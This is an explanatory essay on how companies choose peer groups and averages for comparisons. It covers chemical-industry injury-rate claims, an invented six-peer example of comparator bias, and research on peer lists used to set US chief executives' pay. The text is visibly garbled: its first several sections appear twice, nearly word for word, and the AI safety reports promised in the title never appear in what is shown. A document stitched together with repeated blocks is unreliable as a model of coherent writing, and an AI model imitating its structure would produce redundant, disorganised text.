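# How companies choose what to compare themselves with: peer groups, averages and safety claims, from corporate disclosure to AI safety reports

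## What a comparison set is and how the choice changes the result

A company's comparison set is the group of companies, products, models or past periods it compares a result with. Companies seldom publish a result without one. A mutual fund prints its return next to that of a market index, an employer reports its injury rate beside its industry's average, and an AI developer lists a new model's test scores alongside those of older models. The company usually chooses the set itself, within any limits regulators impose, and a different choice can make the same result worse than the comparison instead of better.

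### What goes into "five times safer"

In *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, the American Chemistry Council (2026) wrote that companies in its Responsible Care programme are five times safer than US manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business overall. The council, a trade association of US chemical makers, requires every member to join the programme. To make these comparisons, someone had to choose which groups to compare, the safety measure, the years, the type of average and the mix of work covered.

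"Safer" here means a lower total recordable incident rate, which counts the work injuries and illnesses that US rules require employers to log, per 100 full-time workers per year. A family living next to a chemical plant would probably worry more about leaks and fires, which are counted separately as process safety events. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% fall in one class of these events since 2017, so the comparison set is the members' own past and includes no other industry. It also reports that the injury rate fell 26% for employees over that period but only 11% for contractors.

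The result also depends on whom the members are compared with. The council's release does not give their injury rate, but it can be estimated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), the official source for US averages, gives a 2024 rate of 2.7 cases per 100 workers in manufacturing, and a fifth of that is about 0.54. The rate for all of private industry (2.3) would be a little over four times the members' rate, and the rate for manufacturing in Texas (1.9 in 2024, according to the Texas Department of Insurance) would be about three and a half times as high. The members' rate would be nearly twice that of finance and insurance (0.3).

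On its page of safety measures, the American Chemistry Council compares its members with retail and agriculture, whose national rates in 2024 were 3.0 and 3.9, both well above the private-sector average. Nobody expects a chemical plant to match a bank, and there is a decent reason to compare it with a shop, because most people would guess that the plant is the more dangerous place to work, when on this measure it is not.

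The choice of whose results to compare with the benchmark matters just as much. In *ABC Report* (2026), Associated Builders and Contractors compared the "top-performing" users of its safety system with the average for US construction and found that their incident rate was 85% lower. But those users were selected for their results. The best performers in any industry beat its average, with or without a safety system, so the gap can't show how much the system contributed.

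The choice of year also affects the result, though less in this case. The manufacturing average fell from 2.7 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025. If the chemical companies' rate stayed at 0.54, the average would fall from 5 times their rate to about 4.6 times.

The kind of average also changes the result, though this is easier to miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides all the injuries in an industry by all the hours worked, so large employers count for more. Suppose an industry has two firms, one with 100 workers and 6 injuries and the other with 900 workers and 18 injuries. The pooled rate is 2.4 per 100 workers, but the simple average of the two firms' rates, 6 and 2, is 4. A newcomer with a rate of 3 would be worse than the pooled rate and better than the simple average. An average may also include the company being compared with it, which makes it a self-inclusive average. For example, the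 manufacturing average includes the chemical makers' own plants. Removing them would raise the average slightly and make the chemical makers' lead a little larger.

The last element is the exposure mix, the shares of easy and hard conditions in which a rate was measured. The official formula counts an hour at a desk the same as an hour beside a reactor. Two equally careful companies might each have 2 injuries per 100 plant workers and 0.3 per 100 office workers. If plant workers make up 80% of the first company's workforce and 40% of the second's, the first reports an overall rate of 1.66 and the second 0.98. Standardisation, which means recalculating both rates on the same exposure mix, would remove the gap.

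### Comparator bias and the six-peer example

A comparison set made of named companies is a peer group. A benchmark index is a published market index against which an investment fund reports its return. Either can flatter, and to say by how much, one needs a second set to hold it against. A neutral comparison set is one picked by a rule that does not look at the results under comparison. "Every listed US chemical company with more than 1,000 employees" is such a rule, and "the rivals we beat last year" isn't. The comparator bias is then:

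comparator bias = mean of the chosen set − mean of the neutral set

with both means on the same measure. For returns, where higher is better, a negative bias flatters the company. For injury rates a positive one does.

Here is an invented case. A company returns 8% in a year. It has six plausible peers, which return 2, 5, 7, 10, 13 and 18%. Their mean is 9.17% and their median 8.5%, so the company trails on both. Now let it name only three peers. There are 20 possible groups of three, and 6 of them have a mean below 8%:

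| Returns of the three peers (%) | Mean (%) | Company's lead (points) | Comparator bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | 4.67 | 3.33 | −4.50 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 5.67 | 2.33 | −3.50 |
| 2, 7, 10 | 6.33 | 1.67 | −2.83 |
| 2, 5, 13 | 6.67 | 1.33 | −2.50 |
| 2, 7, 13 | 7.33 | 0.67 | −1.83 |
| 5, 7, 10 | 7.33 | 0.67 | −1.83 |

Compared with all six peers, the neutral set here, the company is 1.17 points behind. Compared with the most flattering group, it is 3.33 points ahead. The 4.5-point difference is the comparator bias with its sign reversed. The least flattering group (10, 13 and 18) would put the company 5.67 points behind. If the company may also choose the kind of average, it has more ways to come out ahead, since 10 of the 20 groups have a median below its own 8%.

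Someone who picked three names at random would get one of the six groups in the table 30% of the time, and outsiders can build a statistical test from that figure. The bias averages out to zero over all 20 groups, so random selection is fair in the long run, but any single draw may well flatter the company.

A neutrally chosen comparison set can still be a poor one. Usually more than one selection rule is defensible, and a critic who tries several and keeps the harshest is cherry-picking, just as the critic accuses the company of doing. It helps to write the rule before the results are in.

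### Why companies compare at all

Reporting results with no comparison is usually worse than letting companies choose one. For example, official injury statistics show that US private employers recorded about 127,000 work-related illnesses in 2019 and about 545,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Nearly all of the increase was respiratory illness. An employer whose recorded illnesses quadrupled in 2020 had done about as well as everyone else. By 2025 the national count had fallen to about 109,000, so an employer that compared its 2025 count with its 2020 count could report a large improvement that had almost nothing to do with its management.

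The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the theory in 1982, in the setting of employment contracts. In its simplest form, a company's result is the sum of a shock that hits everyone and a part of its own:

company's result = common shock + own part

When a company and its peers take the same shock, subtracting the peers' average result from the company's removes the shock. This leaves the company's own part of the result minus the average of the peers' own parts, which is much closer to what an investor or a board wants to judge. The shock cancels only to the extent that the peers share it. If it hits them half as hard, half of it stays in the company's result, and its managers get praise or blame for something they didn't control.

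So the similarity of the peers matters a good deal, and companies know their rivals better than most outsiders do. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, tested how well US companies use that knowledge when they tie executives' pay to performance against peers. They wrote an algorithm that uses a firm's industry, size and past share returns to assemble the group whose returns moved most closely with the firm's own. Over the following 36 months, the peers that companies had picked explained 54.1% of the firm's returns, and the algorithm's peers explained 50.0%. On average, companies had also chosen 41.5% of the algorithm's peers. For most firms, then, the chosen group serves its purpose in the theory at least as well as a group picked by a mechanical rule would.

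*CEO Power and Nonconforming Reference Group Selection* builds on research showing that investors and analysts prefer comparison groups drawn up by independent bodies and disapprove of custom ones. But earlier studies that Bloomfield and colleagues review found that ready-made indexes filter out less of the common shock than hand-picked peers do. A company may have to choose between a set that people trust and one that measures its performance better, and I see no general answer to which it should prefer.

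## What a comparison set is and how the choice changes the result

A comparison set is the group of companies, products, models or past periods against which a company reports a result. Companies seldom publish a result without one. A mutual fund prints its return next to that of a market index, an employer lists its injury rate beside its industry's average, and an AI developer shows a new model's test scores alongside those of older models. The company usually chooses the set itself, within any limits regulators impose, and a different choice can make it appear behind rather than ahead, even though its own result is the same.

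### What goes into "five times safer"

The American Chemistry Council (2026), in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, wrote that companies in its Responsible Care programme are five times safer than US manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business overall. The council is a trade association of US chemical makers and requires every member to join the programme. Making these comparisons required choosing which groups to compare, which measure and years to use, what kind of average to take and what mix of work to include.

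"Safer" here means a lower total recordable incident rate, which is the yearly number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, counting those that US rules require employers to log. A family living next to a chemical plant would probably worry more about leaks and fires, which are counted separately as process safety events. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that one class of these events has fallen 24% since 2017, which compares the council's members with their own past, not with other industries. It also reports that the injury rate fell 26% for employees over that period but only 11% for contractors.

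The choice of comparison group also changes the result. The council's release does not give the members' own injury rate, but a reader can estimate it roughly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), the official source for US averages, gives a 2024 rate of 2.7 cases per 100 workers for manufacturing. A fifth of that, the members' estimated rate, is about 0.54. The same members would be a little over four times safer than all of private industry (2.3), about three and a half times safer than manufacturing in Texas alone (1.9 in 2024, according to the Texas Department of Insurance), and nearly twice as dangerous as finance and insurance (0.3).

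On its page of safety measures, the American Chemistry Council compares its members with retail and agriculture, whose national rates in 2024 were 3.0 and 3.9, both well above the private-sector average. This is a reasonable choice because most people would guess that a chemical plant is a more dangerous place to work than a shop, and on this measure that isn't true of these companies.

An organization's choice of whom to count as "us" matters just as much. In *ABC Report* (2026), Associated Builders and Contractors compared "top-performing" members who use its safety system with the US construction average and reported that their incident rate was 85% lower. Those members were selected for their results. The best performers in any industry beat its average, with or without a safety system, so the gap can't show how much the system contributed.

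The choice of year also changes the result, though less in this case. The manufacturing average fell from 2.7 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025. If the chemical companies' rate stayed at 0.54, the average would fall from 5 times their rate to about 4.6 times.

The kind of average also changes the result, though this is easier to miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides all the injuries in an industry by all the hours worked, so large employers count for more. Suppose an industry has two firms, one with 100 workers and 6 injuries and the other with 900 workers and 18 injuries. The pooled rate is 2.4 per 100 workers, but the simple average of the two firms' rates, 6 and 2, is 4. A new firm with a rate of 3 would be worse than the pooled rate and better than the simple average. An average may also be self-inclusive, meaning that it includes the company being compared with it. The manufacturing average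 includes the chemical makers' own plants, and removing them would raise it slightly and make the chemical makers' lead a little larger.

The last factor is the exposure mix, the shares of easy and hard conditions behind a rate. The official formula counts an hour at a desk the same as an hour beside a reactor. Two equally careful companies might each have 2 injuries per 100 plant workers and 0.3 per 100 office workers. If plant workers make up 80% of the first company's workforce and 40% of the second's, the first reports a rate of 1.66 and the second 0.98. Standardisation, or recalculating both rates on the same exposure mix, would remove this gap.

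### Comparator bias and the six-peer example

A comparison set made of named companies is a peer group. A benchmark index is a published market index against which an investment fund reports its return. Either can flatter, and to say by how much, one needs a second set to hold it against. A neutral comparison set comes from a rule that does not look at the results under comparison. "Every listed US chemical company with more than 1,000 employees" is such a rule, and "the rivals we beat last year" isn't. The comparator bias is then:

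comparator bias = mean of the chosen set − mean of the neutral set

with both means on the same measure. For returns, where higher is better, a negative bias flatters the company. For injury rates a positive one does.

Here is an invented case. A company returns 8% in a year. It has six plausible peers, which return 2, 5, 7, 10, 13 and 18%. Their mean is 9.17% and their median 8.5%, so the company trails both. Now let it name only three peers. There are 20 possible groups of three, and 6 of them have a mean below 8%:

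| Returns of the three peers (%) | Mean (%) | Company's lead (points) | Comparator bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | 4.67 | 3.33 | −4.50 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 5.67 | 2.33 | −3.50 |
| 2, 7, 10 | 6.33 | 1.67 | −2.83 |
| 2, 5, 13 | 6.67 | 1.33 | −2.50 |
| 2, 7, 13 | 7.33 | 0.67 | −1.83 |
| 5, 7, 10 | 7.33 | 0.67 | −1.83 |

The company is 1.17 points behind the average of all six peers, which is the neutral set here. Against the most flattering group it is 3.33 points ahead, so the comparator bias is 4.5 points. The least flattering group (10, 13 and 18) would put it 5.67 points behind. If the company may also choose the kind of average, it has more flattering comparisons to pick from, because 10 of the 20 groups have a median below its own 8%.

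Three names picked at random would form one of the groups in the table 30% of the time, and outsiders can use that figure to build a statistical test. The bias averages out to zero over all 20 groups, but any single random pick may well make the company look better than it should.

A neutral comparison set can still be a poor one, because "neutral" describes only where the set came from. Usually more than one rule is defensible, and a critic who tries several and keeps the one harshest on the company is doing what they accuse the company of. It helps to write the rule before the results are in.

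### Why companies compare at all

Reporting results without any comparison would usually be worse than letting companies choose one, as the official injury statistics show. US private employers recorded about 127,000 work-related illnesses in 2019 and about 545,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and respiratory illness accounted for the whole increase. An employer whose recorded illnesses quadrupled that year had done about as well as everyone else. By 2025 the national count was down to about 109,000, so an employer that compared itself with its own 2020 figure could report a large improvement that had almost nothing to do with its management.

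The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the theory in 1982, in the setting of employment contracts. In its simplest form, a company's result is the sum of a shock that hits everyone and a part of its own:

company's result = common shock + own part

When a company and its peers take the same shock, subtracting the peers' average result from the company's cancels the shock. This leaves the company-specific part of its result minus the peers' average for that part, which is much closer to what an investor or a board wants to judge. The shock cancels only to the extent that the peers share it. If it hits them half as hard, half of it stays in the result, and managers get praise or blame for something they didn't control.

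So it matters a good deal how similar the peers are, and companies know their rivals better than most outsiders do. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, tested how well US companies use that knowledge when they tie executives' pay to performance against peers. They wrote an algorithm that uses a firm's industry, size and past share returns to assemble the group whose returns moved most closely with the firm's own. Then they checked how well each group tracked the firm over the following 36 months. The companies' own peers explained 54.1% of the firms' returns, and the algorithm's peers explained 50.0%. For most firms, then, the chosen group serves its theoretical purpose about as well as a group picked by a mechanical rule would.

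*CEO Power and Nonconforming Reference Group Selection* starts from the observation that investors and analysts prefer comparison groups from independent bodies and disapprove of custom ones. But earlier studies that Bloomfield and colleagues review found that ready-made indexes filter out less of the common shock than hand-picked peers do. A company may therefore have to choose between a set that investors and analysts trust and one that measures its performance better.

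### Three explanations of a flattering set

Suppose the company in the example publishes a chart with the peers that returned 2, 5 and 7%. It may have chosen them because they really are similar. Perhaps only these three sell the same product in the same region, the region had a bad year, and the company came through it better than they did. Companies usually defend their choice of peers by pointing to such similarities. US firms typically tell shareholders that they chose peers by size, industry, accounting performance and the ratio of market value to book value (Dierynck and Verriest, 2017).

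Habit or convenience could also explain the choice, since a company may still be using a list that someone picked a decade ago and nobody has reviewed. The chemical makers' claim fits this explanation rather well, because the American Chemistry Council's *Workplace Safety* (2009) already used the same two comparison sets. It described members as "four times better" than manufacturing and more than twice as safe as the chemical business. Boards take a similar short cut when they use the same peers to set the chief executive's pay and to judge the company's performance. *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation*, which covers 2006 to 2015, found that about 57% of peers were used for both purposes. The Advisors' Blog (2022) reports the objection that a firm chosen because it competes for the same managers may be a poor choice for filtering out shocks that affect both companies.

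Or someone may have tried all 20 groups and kept the one with the best result. There is evidence that companies do choose peers with the results in view. Bloomfield and colleagues found that when a firm's peers tracked it less closely than the algorithm's peers did, they also tended to be easier to beat, especially where governance was weak. Bakke, Mahmudi and Newton (2020), in *Performance peer groups in CEO compensation contracts*, likewise found that firms mostly choose informative peers but lean towards underperforming ones. In pay comparisons, the favourable peers are those that pay generously. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, found that the number of companies using The Trade Desk as a peer rose from 14 to 28 after The Trade Desk disclosed an $818 million award to its chief executive.

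A single comparison seldom shows which of these explanations is right, because each can produce the same chart. More than one can also apply. A company may keep using a set out of habit after somebody first chose it with the results in mind, and if the set is flattering every year, nobody has much reason to reconsider it. Even with data on many firms, researchers interpret the same pattern differently. *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* treats the double use of peers as opportunism, though convenience might also explain it. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, proposed that firms pick highly paid peers to reward talent that outsiders can't observe, while others had attributed the choice to self-serving boards.

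Evidence from outside the chart helps readers judge whether a comparison set was chosen selectively. Examples include last year's set and the names of companies that meet the stated criteria but are missing. Companies don't always choose comparisons that flatter them. *Who is Talking about Whom* (Ward, 2021) examined 37,380 earnings calls, in which managers discuss quarterly results with analysts, and found that managers were about three percentage points more likely to mention a better-performing peer than a worse one. Ward suggests that managers want investors to place their company in the same class as the better one.

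### False numbers and chosen comparisons

A comparison can be flattering even when every figure in it is true. In the six-peer example, the 8%, the peers' returns and the arithmetic are all correct. Flattering comparisons and false numbers are separate problems that need different checks.

The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) illustrates the simpler problem by giving the members' advantage over manufacturing as "5X" in large type and "4x" in the text below. Unless the two figures refer to different years, at least one is wrong, and a reader would need the members' injury logs and the official table to determine which. The Council also states that it does not independently verify its members' data, so an outsider can't assume that the underlying rate is right either.

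Associated Builders and Contractors also described its members' 85% lower rate as "686% safer". Both figures describe the same gap, since the industry's rate is about 6.86 times that of the top performers, but a reader who sees only the larger figure will probably overestimate it. Checking the injury logs would not correct that mistake or reveal that the comparison is between top performers and everybody. To see that, the reader has to know who else could have been in each group and what the result would have been if they were included.

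## Peers in US proxy statements: shareholder returns and chief executives' pay

Before each annual meeting, a listed US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which sets out what they will vote on and what the top executives earn. In this document and the annual report, the company may disclose up to three sets of peers. It may compare its share returns with one set, tie executives' share awards to its rank in another, and use a third to decide what to pay the chief executive. The company looks better if the peers in the first two sets perform badly and those in the third pay their chief executives well, which makes a generous package look ordinary.

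### What companies have to disclose

The return graph is the oldest of these disclosures. Since the early 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, has required most listed companies to publish a line graph of their total shareholder return (share-price gains plus reinvested dividends) over five years. The graph must also show a broad market index and either a published industry index or a group of peers that the company has picked itself. A company that changes its index must explain why and show both the old and new indexes that year.

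Under some share awards, a company promises its executives more shares the higher it ranks among named companies. The firm in the six-peer example returned 8% and beat three of its six peers. Suppose its award grants the target number of shares for beating half the peers and twice that for beating three quarters, with a straight line in between. The executives would receive the target number. If the board had named a company that returned 4% instead of the one that returned 18%, the firm would have beaten four of the six, and the executives would have received two thirds more shares.

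To set its chief executive's pay, a board looks up what the peers' chief executives earn and aims for some point in that range, usually the median. Before 2006, companies did not have to tell shareholders which peers they used. In August of that year, the SEC required companies that benchmark pay to identify the benchmark and its components, "including component companies", for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2006.

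Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, collected the first year's peer lists from companies in the S&P 500 and the S&P MidCap 400, two indexes of large and medium-sized US firms. They found explicit lists at 657 of 896 companies, averaging about 18 names. Five of the rest said they didn't use peers, and most of the others were too vague to check. The New York Times Company, for instance, said it compared its executives' pay with that at 80 US companies of similar revenue but didn't name them.

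One of the lists they quote, from the food company Heinz, shows how a pay group can differ from a returns group. Nine of Heinz's sixteen pay peers came from the group it used for shareholder returns. It added the other seven, "highly regarded" consumer-goods companies including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Procter & Gamble, because it competed with them for talent. That reason is respectable, since a ketchup maker and a shampoo maker can easily compete for the same chief executive even if they don't share many business shocks. But most of the seven were also very big companies, which tend to pay more.

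At Heinz, 56% of the pay peers were also returns peers, close to the 57% that *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* reported for 2006 to 2015. Albuquerque and colleagues cite work showing that about a third of the firms that disclose pay peers also disclose performance peers, and that only 20 to 30% of those use the same group for both. The two findings are compatible because two lists can share most of their names without being identical. A company that wanted a single list to make its chief executive's pay look modest and its returns look strong would need peers that pay their chief executives well and perform poorly.

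### Weak peers for returns

Lewellen, Park and Ro studied the return graphs in 1996, a few years after the SEC introduced them. According to Faulkender and Yang's summary, managers chose benchmarks that were biased downward, so the graphs overstated the companies' relative performance. The bias appeared in the broad market indexes as well as the industry and peer benchmarks, which is a little surprising because a company has far fewer broad indexes than possible peers to choose from.

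Companies can easily select peers this way for the graph, because they draw it after the five years of returns are known and can see which peers lagged. For an award, the board names the peers at the start of the period, so a board that wants easy opponents has to guess who will do badly. Bakke and colleagues and Bloomfield and colleagues still found a lean towards easier peers in these awards, where it would be reasonable to expect less bias. Both also found most firms' peers informative, so the evidence fits a modest tilt in otherwise sensible lists better than wholesale gaming.

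Ward's finding that managers on earnings calls mention better-performing peers more often is evidence against the idea that they always choose weak peers. But a manager who mentions a stronger rival on a call doesn't have to print the two companies' returns side by side, and no bonus depends on the remark. The manager gains from the association, much as Heinz did from adding Procter & Gamble to its pay group. Whether choosing impressive peers is modest therefore depends on whether the company has to outperform them or is only associated with them.

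### Well-paid peers for pay

The choice of pay peers became a matter of public argument over the $187 million pay package of Richard Grasso, who ran the New York Stock Exchange from 1995 to 2003. In 2002 the exchange compared itself with sixteen financial companies, none of them a stock exchange and many of them several times its size. Its own pay consultant, Hewitt, acknowledged that the list did not follow the usual criteria. But Grasso's predecessor had gone on to run the insurer Aetna, his successor came from Citicorp, and a later head of the exchange left for Merrill Lynch. Aetna, Merrill Lynch and Citicorp's parent, Citigroup, were all on the list. It therefore looks fairly sensible as a record of where such people work, even though it looks absurd by company size.

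Faulkender and Yang, who tell this story, tested whether companies in general favour peers with well-paid chief executives, after allowing for reasons of this kind. They paired each of their 657 companies with every other company in the two indexes and recorded which of the roughly 594,000 pairs were actual peer choices (about 1.5%).

They then used a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that one company would name another as a peer. The model included things a board might properly care about, such as industry, sales, assets, market value and index membership. It also accounted for whether both chief executives chaired their boards and whether a top executive had moved between the two companies since 1992. For two S&P 500 companies whose chief executives were also chairmen, the estimated chance was 0.66% if they differed in both industry and size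 and 62% if they matched on both. Between companies of similar size in different industries, a past move by an executive raised the chance from about 5% to 30%. So boards seem to follow the criteria they give shareholders.

Companies were also more likely to choose peers whose chief executives were better paid. In Faulkender and Yang's model, a candidate in the same narrow industry had a 65.5% chance of selection if its chief executive's pay was one standard deviation above average and a 55.1% chance if it was one below, with everything else equal.

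To measure the difference in dollars, the study matched each chosen peer with the unchosen company that had the closest estimated chance of selection, leaving pay out of the estimate. The matched companies are a neutral comparison set in the sense used here, and the difference in pay is the comparator bias, except that Faulkender and Yang took the median difference within each firm's list. Averaged over all firms, chosen peers paid $1.19 million more than their matches. At the median firm the difference was about $470,000, or 10.7%, so a minority of firms with very large gaps pulls the average up. At 35% of firms the median difference was negative, meaning that the chosen peers typically paid less than their matches.

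The gap was larger at firms where one would expect the chief executive to have more influence. The median gap in total pay was about $776,000 at firms whose directors sat on many other boards, against $248,000 elsewhere. It was also $776,000 where the chief executive had been in the job for more than five and a half years, against $130,000 for newer ones. Short peer lists had a much larger gap than long ones ($860,000 against $162,000), perhaps because a few high-paying peers can move the median of a short list. Firms whose chief executive also chaired the board were a partial exception, with a larger gap in salary and bonus but a slightly smaller one in total pay.

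Boards seem to take the list into account when they set pay, so bias in it matters. In Faulkender and Yang's data, 1% higher median pay among the named peers went with 0.58% higher pay at the company, after allowing for its size, performance and risk. Median pay at companies of similar size in the same industry had no reliable effect once the named peers were included in the calculation. This doesn't prove that the list causes the pay. A board might settle on a figure first and then look for a list that supports it, which would be worse but would produce the same correlation.

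### The dispute over natural peers

All these estimates depend on which companies researchers treat as "natural peers", the ones a disinterested board would have named. Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011) applied much the same approach as Faulkender and Yang to 707 firms and agreed that peer groups push pay upward. But they reported a gap of 8.0% for S&P 500 companies and just 0.7% for smaller ones. They included candidates from outside the two indexes, allowed firms to differ in their general tendency to name peers, and modeled larger and smaller candidates differently.

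Albuquerque and colleagues applied both designs to the same companies for 2006 to 2008. Faulkender and Yang's design produced an average gap of 13.3%, and Bizjak's produced one of 3.7%. When they removed the separate treatment of larger and smaller candidates from Bizjak's design, along with the firms' own tendencies, the gap rose to 18%.

Large companies pay more, so a company can bias its peer list by filling it with somewhat larger companies. If a model includes a preference for larger peers as a normal part of choosing them, it matches each large peer with another large company, and part of the bias disappears from the measurement. If the model leaves that preference out, a legitimate preference for larger companies, for example because the next chief executive will come from one, counts as bias. The data can't settle which model is right.

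Cadman and Carter (2014) argued that the earlier studies had used the wrong natural peers. According to their critics de Vaan, Elbers and DiPrete (*Obscured Transparency?*, 2019), Cadman and Carter built each company's natural group from the peers it named, the peers those companies named in turn, and any company that named it. This method is attractive because it lets the companies themselves show who competes with whom for managers, and it would pick up links that industry codes miss, like the one between the stock exchange and Aetna. With these groups, the bias was smaller and predicted pay less well.

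De Vaan and colleagues object that if the named list is biased, a natural group built from it will be too. For example, a company with $2 billion in sales might name only companies with $10 billion. Those companies name others of their own size, so most of the "natural" group also has sales of $10 billion, and the first company's list appears fair. The objection seems logically right to me, though how much it matters depends on how many lists are skewed in this way. De Vaan and colleagues add that Cadman and Carter still found some effect of biased lists on pay.

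They have a related complaint about Faulkender and Yang, whose method looks for companies similar to the peer that the firm named, when the aim should be to find companies similar to the firm itself. Their own solution starts from reciprocated nominations, in which two companies name each other. A company that names a much larger and richer one will seldom find the compliment returned, so a mutual choice is less likely to be an attempt to look up. The method has four steps:

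1. Estimate, from revenue, market value, number of employees, assets, state, industry and coverage by stock analysts, the chance that any two companies would name each other.
2. For a company with, say, 16 named peers, divide the potential peers into two sets by size, using one of the four size measures picked at random.
3. Draw eight companies from each set, giving those with a higher chance of a mutual nomination a higher chance of selection, and repeat the draw several hundred times.
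4. Divide the median pay in the named group by the median pay in the simulated groups.

A ratio of 1 means no bias. Drawing equal numbers from the two size sets in the third step prevents a preference for larger peers from being counted as natural. The repetition also shows how much the median varies between defensible groups. Where it varies a lot, a board has more room to choose a flattering group that it can still defend. De Vaan and colleagues found larger biases at such companies. Their model predicted a ratio of about 1.3 for a company with median performance, and about 1.15 for one with better performance and less room for choice.

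| Study | Natural peers | How much more the named peers paid |
|---|---|---|
| Faulkender and Yang | Unchosen companies most like the chosen peers | 10.7% at the median firm |
| Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen | Similar, with larger and smaller candidates treated differently | 8.0% for S&P 500 firms, 0.7% for others |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | Both designs above, on the same firms | 13.3% and 3.7% on average |
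| de Vaan and colleagues | Simulated groups based on mutual nominations | About 30% predicted at median performance |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different years and firms and use different kinds of average. Every design shows some upward bias, including those used by researchers who don't think it is sinister, but the size of the bias is much less certain. I would trust the reciprocated nominations more than the other methods, but companies can see one another's lists. If two firms with well-paid chief executives get into the habit of naming each other, their choice is biased even though it is mutual.

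### Rewarding talent or serving the chief executive

Albuquerque and colleagues accept that firms name well-paid peers but explain it as a reward for talent. They argue that a board with an unusually able chief executive needs to compare that person with other able ones, who earn more.

To test this, they measured each firm's pay gap and divided it into a part explained by the chief executive's talent and a part explained by self-serving behaviour. Their stand-ins for talent were the chief executive's past share returns and profits relative to the market and the industry, the market value of the companies the person had worked for in the previous three years, and the number of non-negative press articles about them. Their stand-ins for self-serving behaviour were signs of weak oversight, such as busy directors, directors who joined after the chief executive, and defences against takeover.

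They checked the division against later performance. If the talent part reflects talent, it should be associated with better performance, and in most versions of the test it was. The self-serving part was associated with worse performance or with no difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in the talent part was associated with about $1,811,000 more pay a year, compared with about $184,000 for the same increase in the self-serving part. This tenfold difference is the largest they report. When they measured self-serving behaviour directly and treated the remainder as talent, the talent part's effect on pay was a little under twice that of the self-serving part.

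De Vaan and colleagues object that a board with a star chief executive could say so openly, by naming ordinary peers and paying at the 75th percentile. Companies do sometimes aim that high. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, named 23 peers and set its target at the median for salary, the 65th percentile for bonuses and the 75th for shares. With a biased list, a board can pay the same amount while making it look average. De Vaan and colleagues also say that in their data, the talent measures explain only about 5% of the variation in the bias and don't account for the link between bias and pay.

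The second objection is a strong one, because it concerns how much of the gap talent can explain at all. Talent could explain ten times as much of the gap as self-serving behaviour does and still explain little of it. One of the strongest indicators of talent, the market value of the companies a chief executive has worked for, is also partly an indicator of size, because for someone who has stayed at one company it is just that company's value. Albuquerque and colleagues control for size when they predict pay, which helps. Several of their signs of weak oversight, which they use to measure self-serving behaviour, were not related to the gap as expected. Low ownership by institutions and insiders, for instance, went with a smaller gap. If these signs are poor measures of self-serving behaviour, the study will underestimate its effect. Albuquerque and colleagues warn that they are testing the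 measures and the theory together.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different things, such as after a company has had a bad year. If companies use the list to reward talent, it should lean further upward after good results, but if they use it to protect the chief executive, it should do so after bad ones, when high pay is hardest to defend. The studies conflict. Albuquerque and colleagues found larger gaps where past share returns had been good, though the correlation was weak (0.07). De Vaan and colleagues found larger gaps where companies had missed their financial targets. I lean towards the second study because it covers eleven years rather than three, and measures bias against the company's own size rather than its peers' size. I would still like to see both definitions of bias tested on the same bad years.

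Changes to a company's peer list offer another way to test whether talent explains the bias in peer selection. De Vaan and DiPrete, in *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, a working paper, point out that talent is fairly stable. If neither the company nor the peer has changed its chief executive since last year, ability gives the board no reason to add or drop that peer because of what it pays. Yet between 71% and 75% of the companies in their data changed at least one peer each year. They conclude that many changes served to keep an existing bias in place and that talent can't generally explain the bias. However, a board's opinion of someone's talent may change even if the talent doesn't. After three good years, directors may reasonably decide that they underrated their chief executive, so the test has to allow for recent performance, as de Vaan and DiPrete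 recognise.

They also report that companies with more biased lists pay their chief executives at a lower percentile of the list, and they interpret this as a way of making high pay look moderate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a company replaces its peers with companies that pay their chief executives more and leaves its own pay unchanged, its percentile falls whatever the intent.

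Shareholders presumably care most about whether companies that listed better-paid peers later did better. Faulkender and Yang's follow-up study, *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (2012), found no sign that greater bias predicted higher share returns relative to the industry. But the result depends on which companies are treated as natural peers. Using the gap as a whole, Albuquerque and colleagues found no reliable link with later share returns under Faulkender and Yang's design and a positive one under Bizjak's.

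### Whether disclosure reduced the bias

The 2006 rule was meant to let shareholders see a padded peer list and object to it. Its timing also let Faulkender and Yang compare lists from before and after the change. Most companies settle their peers by March, and the SEC announced the final rule at the end of August, so most boards drew up their 2006 lists without knowing they would have to publish them. Boards knew about the requirement when they drew up the lists for 2007 to 2009.

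The average pay gap between chosen peers and their matches rose from $1.285 million in 2006 to $1.553 million in 2009, or from 14% to 17%. Over the same period, the typical pay of named peers rose by about $500,000, while average pay across the two indexes fell by about $460,000. When companies changed their peer lists, the peers they added paid $1.54 million more on average than similar companies they could have added. The peers they dropped paid slightly less than similar ones they kept, but over the three years combined that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

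It is safer to say that the bias didn't fall than that it grew, because the result depends on how peers are weighted. The figures above give every peer the same weight, so companies with long lists count for more. When Faulkender and Yang instead took one median figure per company, the average gap hardly changed ($1.40 million in 2006 and $1.37 million in 2009), although the gap at the median company still rose.

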